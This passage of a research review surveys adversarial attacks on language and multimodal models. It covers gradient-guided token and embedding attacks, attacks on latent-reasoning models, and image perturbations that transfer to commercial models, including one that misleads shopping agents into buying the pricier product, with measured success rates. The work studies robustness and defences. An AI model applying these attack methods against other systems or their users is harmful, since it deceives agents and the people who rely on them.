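| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
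| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These losses are far smaller than those from attacks on image networks, but the changes are closer to random noise than to an attack. Word-level changes also caused losses in the largest models. The small losses from paraphrase may understate its effect, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and could have made some questions clearer. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

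Individual answers can also change even when the average does not. Romanou and colleagues estimate that the form of the prompt accounts for about half of the variation in correctness in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each test only once, so these shares include any randomness in the models' answers and are upper limits.

Open-ended answers also vary with wording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether four models gave in to attempts to change their answers, using three phrasings of each of 90 test items. For all four models, results agreed only moderately across phrasings. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested five chat models on 120 tasks and found that certain types of paraphrase could improve performance considerably.

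### Linearity among token vectors

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so gradients and the linear explanation apply to them directly. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) used this to train classifiers on perturbed embeddings instead of altered text. But as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes, the perturbed embeddings typically no longer correspond to any word. Real texts are isolated points in this space, so someone who can only type text can't produce the embeddings between them.

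The gradient can still guide a search among real tokens. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one token's embedding, replacing embedding e with e′ changes the loss by approximately

g · (e′ − e)

*HotFlip* (2017) used this estimate to find single-character changes that made a classifier give the wrong answer. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), one gradient calculation replaces a separate run of the model for every possible swap, or about 2.6 million runs in the 20-token example. The estimate can be wrong because a swap isn't an infinitesimal step, but it only has to be good enough to pick promising candidates.

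Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the same approximation to prompts with the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be the model's internal vectors for two such prompts, and p(y) the probability of the correct next token. If the model is roughly linear between them, then

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

They calculated the limit on the right-hand side at each layer of eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70, so the limit still increased. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive to wording.

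Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image network draws pictures of the same category together. This comparison is weaker than it looks. They scaled the image network's vectors to length 1, but they can't have done the same for the language model, since vectors of that length can't be 70 apart. The distances may grow simply because the language model's vectors get longer in later layers. A high upper limit on the change in the answer also doesn't mean that the answer will change much, and the linear approximation may be poor over such distances. Liu and Chu did find that forcing the two vectors to be equal at one layer made the model less sensitive, but we would expect a similar result in any network.

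Their comparison of different kinds of changes is more informative. In a 4-billion-parameter model given open-ended instructions, typing errors moved the internal vectors most, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capital letters, and then paraphrases. A typing error can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Readers would probably rank the changes in the opposite order, since they correct typing errors automatically. Like Tramèr and colleagues' pixel norms, distance inside the model does not closely match how much a change matters to people.

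### Controlling output through internal vectors

Some of the concentration theorems don't require a continuous space, so they can apply to text. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody's result implies that in a text of 10,000 independent random tokens, changing about 100 would be enough to fool a model. But the tokens in real text depend heavily on one another, and the theorem lets the attacker substitute any token, even one that changes the meaning. It therefore doesn't show that paraphrases must be able to fool a model.

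*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) tested a related idea, that adversarial examples arise because a network's input has many more dimensions than its output. This is hard to test on image networks because they have few categories. A language model can produce a sequence of any length, so Fort could vary the size of the output as well as the input. In each trial, Fort chose a random text and a random target sequence, then used gradients to alter the embeddings of the text's first *a* tokens until the model continued the text with exactly that sequence.

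The longest target that the attack could produce in half of the trials followed

t = κa

where κ is the number of output tokens controlled by one altered embedding. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 120 to 130. In the 70-million-parameter version, it was 24, and a single altered embedding still controlled about eight output tokens when 2,000 random tokens separated it from the target.

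Fort then compared how many bits of input the attacker controls with how many bits of output the attacker can control as a result. An embedding in the smaller model has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Each output token is one of about 50,000, which takes 15.6 bits to specify, so 24 tokens take about 375 bits. The attacker therefore needs roughly 22 bits of input for each bit of output. Across the five Pythia models, the ratio ranged from 15 to 25.

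When Fort replaced tokens instead of altering embeddings, it took about eight input tokens to control one output token, or about eight input bits per output bit. Altering an embedding is thus about 200 times as powerful per token, but the number of input bits needed per output bit differs by a factor of only 2.6 between the two attacks. Fort takes this similarity as support for the dimension hypothesis, and suggests that splitting text into tokens is in some sense a powerful defence.

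However, Fort did not limit the size of the changes to the embeddings. The experiments measure how much information an attacker can pass through a few vectors, and we would expect this amount to grow with the number of vectors even in a model that ignored every small change. The results don't show that slightly altered embeddings produce wrong answers. The predicted link with dimension was also loose. Pythia-2.8B has longer embeddings than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ (105), and Phi-1 has embeddings of the same length as Pythia-1.4B's but a κ of 43.

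### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. A newer type replaces these steps with around ten hidden vectors, which is faster but moves the reasoning into a continuous space. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes models easier to fool. They used gradients to find a few tokens that led the model to a wrong answer when placed before an unchanged maths problem.

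The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with no added tokens and with five.

| Model | Form of reasoning | Original problems | Five added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written | 40.67% | 25.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.33% | 61.44% |
| CODI, built on Llama 3.2 1B | Hidden vectors | 56.00% | 3.89% |
| CoLaR, built on the DeepSeek model | Hidden vectors | 27.33% | 0.22% |

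Three other models that reason in hidden vectors fell below 5%. Part of this gap could come from the attack, because gradients pass more easily through a few vectors than through a long written solution. But the models with hidden reasoning also did worse when Chen and colleagues used a fixed set of irrelevant sentences containing numbers, which required no gradients. The models also differ in training, so hidden reasoning may not be the only cause.

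Chen and colleagues tested whether the attacks did their damage through the hidden vectors by swapping the vectors between original and attacked problems. CODI's accuracy on original problems fell from 56% to 33% when it received the vectors from the attacked versions. Its accuracy on attacked problems rose from 2.67% to 25.67% when it received the original vectors. The vectors therefore account for much of CODI's fragility, but not all of it. In RoT, another of the models, using the attacked vectors with original problems lowered accuracy only from 24.33% to 23.67%, so its answers to original problems hardly depended on the vectors.

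The tokens that fooled CODI provide some evidence for fragile features in text. Numbers appeared in 70.06% of the five-token attacks on CODI but in only 0.93% of those on Llama. When Chen and colleagues excluded tokens with numbers, the attack reduced CODI's accuracy to 26%, compared with 7.78% with any token allowed. Numbers are useful clues in maths problems, and CODI apparently depends on them even when they are irrelevant to the question. This resembles the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, though a reader can easily see the added numbers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether a new model could learn anything useful from the attacks alone, which was the key experiment for images.

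Superposition should also carry over, since Pythia-1.4B scores about 50,000 possible next tokens from only 2,048 values. But none of these studies varied the overlap between features to test whether it affects robustness.

### Model size and adversarial training

Larger language models perform better on most tasks, so they might also be more robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this with classifiers built from Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and from a newer family, Qwen2.5. Their main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of each text. The design of two tasks guaranteed that the correct label stayed the same, and the researchers checked samples from the other tasks to make sure it did.

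Size alone doesn't reliably make a text classifier robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed.

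Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and unaltered texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training normally lowers image networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

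A likely reason for this difference is that a classifier can learn to ignore a string of odd tokens at the end of a text without giving up any useful features. Results for other positions support this explanation. When Howe and colleagues inserted the tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

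## What carries over to multimodal models

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text. An attacker can change an image's pixel values by amounts too small to see, which is impossible with text tokens. The language model still receives a sequence of vectors, but those that come from an image don't have to match any entry in a vocabulary.

### From pixels to the language model

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, divide the process into encoding, fusion and output. In a common design, a vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 of them. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses. The language model then reads them together with the embeddings of the user's text:

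answer = G( [ P(E(x)) ; T ] )

Here x is the image, E the encoder, P the projector, T the text embeddings and G the language model. Every step before the choice of each output token is continuous, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, just as with an image classifier.

An attacker also has far more inputs to choose from with an image than with text. If each of the image's 150,528 pixel values can change by at most 8/255, each has up to 17 options, and the number of possible images has about 185,000 digits. Changing one token in a 20-token text gives only about 2.6 million possible texts.

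An image has many acceptable descriptions rather than one correct label. Slightly altering a photograph of a dog doesn't change which descriptions are acceptable, so a model that describes a boat is wrong.

Developers usually train the image encoder before connecting it to a language model. Many use CLIP, which Salvatore and colleagues found would match static to almost any phrase. Jain and colleagues point out that multimodal models inherit such weaknesses from their encoders.

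An attacker with access to a multimodal model's weights can fool it with very small changes to an image. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, using 100 ImageNet photographs and ℓ∞ budgets of 0.002 to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets equal about 0.5 to 1.3 intensity levels in an 8-bit image. With a budget of 0.003, one model described a photograph of an ambulance as an unrelated car crash, and another reported "Green Slime" in a picture of a flower.

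### Tests on commercial models in 2026

Attackers don't have the weights of commercial models, so they have to rely on transfer. In October, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) published the most recent large test, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target images. Using only open models, they altered each photograph, with a budget of 16/255, so that its internal vectors resembled those of its target. They asked commercial models to describe the altered photograph and the target in at most 25 words each, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was at least 0.5.

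In August 2026, the attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average against five recent models. The table also gives results for three of their predecessors on the same image pairs and for the earlier attack that had performed best on average.

| Model | New attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
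| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

Chance similarity between descriptions can't explain these figures, because the least effective attack in the comparison succeeded only 0.1% of the time on average against six older commercial models.

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were harder to fool than their predecessors, while the newer Google model was slightly easier. The pattern holds for both attacks, so it probably reflects real differences between the models. The cause is hard to identify because the companies don't publish the designs of their encoders. But attacks have improved faster than the models, and the new attack fools every GPT-5.6 model more often than the earlier one fooled GPT-5.5.

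A budget of 16/255 is four times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and some people might notice such a change in a smooth area like the sky. Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made relatively few errors with changes of this size, so the altered photographs should still count as adversarial examples, but "imperceptible" overstates how hard the changes are to see. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the budget matters. Across GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, their attack succeeded 4.0% of the time at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. An attack counted as successful only if the model described the chosen target, so any other wrong description counted as a failed attack.

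The success rate also depends on how similar the two descriptions must be. Yuan and colleagues scored the same attacks with four thresholds at a budget of 16/255:

| Required similarity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning | 92.7% | 74.0% | 59.9% | 15.0% |

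At the strictest threshold, success ranged from 3.3 to 15.0% across all nine commercial models and reasoning variants. GPT-4o was instructed to give scores this high only to descriptions nearly identical in meaning, and scores between 0.5 and 0.7 to those with the same subject but missing details or a different perspective. The low figures therefore show that the attack often conveys the target's main subject but rarely its details, not that the models recognised the original photograph.

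Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before it starts to reason, so the model has only corrupted evidence to reason from.

Such errors can have practical consequences when a model acts on what it sees. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) gave shopping agents screenshots of a cheap and an expensive product and told them to buy the cheaper one. They altered only the picture of the expensive product, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One agent, built on an open model, then chose the expensive product in 82% of 200 scenarios, compared with 4% for unaltered pictures and 7% for random noise of the same size. The price was still legible, but the underlying model's share of attention on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The same kind of attack misled GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet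 in 35 to 41% of scenarios. These are older models, and the test assumed the attacker knew the page layout.

### What the encoders have in common

Yuan and colleagues computed their perturbations on three versions of CLIP. When they used only one version, the success rate fell from 43% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. A perturbation that fools a single encoder apparently depends largely on that encoder's quirks, like the "adversarial bugs" that Crawford and colleagues measured in classifiers. One that fools three encoders is more likely to change something that other encoders also use.

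If transfer depends on this shared structure, attacks made on CLIP should work less well on encoders that differ from it, but the evidence for such a drop is mixed. Yuan and colleagues also tested six open models with encoders from the CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP families. Success rates on five of them were between 57.3% and 87.1%, so the perturbations must transfer to at least some encoders outside the CLIP family.

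Gemma 3 27B was the exception, with an attack success rate of 28.0%. Four weak attacks that almost never worked on the other models succeeded 9 to 16% of the time on Gemma 3, with an average similarity of 0.22 to 0.27, so some of its descriptions evidently score well without a successful attack. The 28.0% rate may therefore understate Gemma 3's robustness, but the unusual baseline makes the model a poor test of whether the encoder's family is the reason.

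### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically when attacks transfer between networks. Suppose one network stores two numbers and uses the first as its score. A second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and uses the second. The two networks give the same answer to every input, so any altered input affects them equally. But if an attacker directly adds 0.5 to the first stored number in each network, the first network's score rises by 0.5 and the second's doesn't change.

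The general version starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and computes the score

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

Both scores come from the same function, so replacing x with x + δ changes them by the same amount, and every attack on the input transfers perfectly.

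Now add a perturbation δ to the representation instead. The first network's score changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · Qδ

These two changes are equal for every possible δ only if Qᵀw = w, which a typical Q does not satisfy. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack on the first network is δ = εw/‖w‖. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is

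R = w · Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ

The last step holds if Q is a rotation or reflection, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, R is equally likely to be positive or negative and has a typical size of 1/√H. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.016, so the second network typically shows less than 2% of the effect, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. The probability that |R| is at least 0.1 is below three in a billion.

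The first half of this result, that input attacks transfer, is true of any two identical functions. Real networks that are equally accurate on photographs can still respond differently to altered ones, so the proof doesn't show that input attacks must transfer between them. Its main contribution is the second half, which shows that even when two networks agree on every input, an attack on one network's representation has almost no chance of transferring to the other.

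To test this on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seed, to about 95% accuracy each. They then searched for a single perturbation that would move 20 images from one category into a chosen wrong category, adding it either to the pixels or to the output of one of four layers. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, even when the researchers had optimised them against seven networks at once. First-layer perturbations occasionally transferred, perhaps because separately trained networks differ least there. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, so the experiment is evidence about transfer rather than about imperceptible changes.

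### Why some images transfer and others don't

Two earlier studies found that images designed to override one multimodal model's safety training rarely worked on other models, although text designed to do the same often did. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by treating an image as an attack on the language model's representations. They argue that the projector converts the image into vectors that only that language model uses, whereas text is a format all the models share.

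Their measurements support this account. When different models processed the same 100 images, no two models produced similar vectors just after the projector. Attacks did transfer when they skipped the encoder and projector and directly optimised the vectors entering the language model. Attacks on internal vectors also transferred between fine-tuned versions of one language model, where the average cosine similarity between the versions' representations was above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and the attacks mostly failed.

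This account can't apply to every image attack, since Jia and colleagues' altered photographs transferred to commercial models most of the time. Images also differ from internal vectors because two multimodal models receive the same pixels. If the models computed the same function of those pixels, the proof would guarantee perfect transfer.

The purpose of the perturbation may explain the difference. Encoders trained on similar pictures should largely use the same patterns to recognize a dog, so a perturbation that adds those patterns can affect many of them. Forcing a language model to produce particular words, however, depends on the exact vectors that one projector outputs. This resembles the distinction between Ilyas and colleagues' predictive features, which networks share, and Nakkiran's bugs, which they don't. The explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study compared the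 two kinds of perturbation on the same models. Gupta and colleagues tested only models that connect a separate encoder to a language model, not models trained on images and text together from the start.

### The gap between image and text vectors

An attacker only has to move an image across a decision boundary to fool a classifier. A model that writes descriptions has no such boundary, and its answer depends on the exact position of the image's vector.

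Although CLIP learned to match images with text, its image vectors cluster in one region and its text vectors in another. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, define the direction between the two regions as

g = average text vector − average image vector

Sawai and Zhou altered 350 photographs so that each photograph's vector resembled that of a phrase naming a wrong category. As this similarity increases, an ordinary attack tends to move the image's vector out of the image region and towards the text region. Sawai and Zhou controlled the vector's position along g and gave the results to a captioning program. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong category was among the ten categories, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption. Unaltered photographs met this condition 2.0% of the time.

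Attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when they kept the altered vectors on the image side, 44.0% when they ignored the vectors' position, and 36.0% when they put them on the text side. Each figure is for the similarity level that worked best for that attack. Nearly all attacks of the first two kinds fooled CLIP as a classifier, so fooling the encoder is not enough to control the caption.

The position matters even when similarity is equal. With ImageBind, another encoder, taking the position into account raised the attack's captioning success from 45% to 56% at a similarity of 0.7. But when the task was to find a matching picture in a collection, accounting for position helped at only three of nine similarity levels and made the attack worse at five.

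A captioner trained on text vectors was also easier to fool from the image side, at 72.0% compared with 57.4%, so the difference can't be due only to a captioner trained on image vectors handling vectors from the text region poorly. The budget of 32/255 is also well above the usual limits, so these results are better evidence of how an altered vector affects a caption than of why tiny changes can alter the vector.

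### Directions that a layer nearly erases

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues studied what the attack does deeper in the network. Many layers multiply a vector by a matrix, which preserves or stretches the vector in some directions and shrinks it in others. Suppose a layer keeps the first of two coordinates unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.001. The vector (1, 0) passes through unchanged. If an attack turns it into (0.1, 0.995), its length stays the same, but the layer outputs roughly (0.1, 0.001), so about 90% of the signal disappears.

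Attacks seem to drift towards the directions that a layer nearly erases, even when they aren't designed to. The researchers ran an existing attack that only pushes a model's internal vectors away from their original values. In two kinds of layers, the altered vectors lay more along these directions, but not in the attention layers. Deliberately steering vectors towards these directions made attacks on Qwen2.5-VL stronger. Steering them towards the directions that a layer amplifies most did only minor damage, although the usual worry about robustness is that layers amplify small changes.

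The attack's added effect was smallest on Gemma 3, where the attack lowered the word overlap with the original answer by at most 3.1% more than the strongest earlier attack did. The maximum was 18.9% on LLaVA-1.5 and 97.9% on Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma 3 also has the smallest share of layers that shrink some direction to less than a thousandth of its length, at 12% of those examined, compared with 25% in Qwen2.5-VL and 28% in LLaVA-1.5. But the added effect was much smaller on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL, even though LLaVA-1.5 has a slightly higher share of these layers, so the share doesn't predict the damage well.

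This mechanism explains how a model can lose information about a picture, but not how an attack makes the model describe a particular different picture, or why changes of about one grey level move the internal vectors so far.

### Robust encoders

If the damage occurs mainly in the encoder, retraining the rest of the model should do little good. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested this with LLaVA, an open model that connects a vision encoder to a language model through a projector. The projector and language model were adversarially trained on images chosen to raise the loss of the model's full answer. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this training made the model worse on both unaltered and attacked images. With a robust encoder, it raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by another 4.3%.

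A likely reason is that later layers can't recover information the encoder has lost. If an altered dog and an unaltered boat produce nearly the same vectors, the language model has to describe them in nearly the same way. Training it to output "dog" for the first also pushes it to output "dog" for the second, or to rely less on the image.

Most earlier defences adversarially trained CLIP while keeping its vectors close to their original values, so that existing language models could still use them. Malik and colleagues dropped this restriction and trained the multimodal model around encoders that were already robust. Their model's accuracy on questions about attacked images was on average 11.7% higher than that of models with the restricted encoders.

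Not every robust encoder works well in this role. To predict which ones would, the researchers learned a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and tested whether the mapped vectors could still be used to recognise categories from their names under attack. Encoders adversarially trained on huge collections of captioned images did well, but those adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Robustness on a fixed list of categories therefore doesn't guarantee robustness for the open-ended descriptions that a multimodal model must give.

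Malik and colleagues also found a defence for ordinary models that takes less computation. Applying strong random transformations to each image before encoding it raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker in this test knew the model's weights but not that the image would be transformed, and a perturbation built to survive such processing could do better. Jia and colleagues designed their attack to tolerate changes in brightness and colour. Six ways of compressing, filtering or cleaning the image lowered its average success rate on six commercial models from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%.
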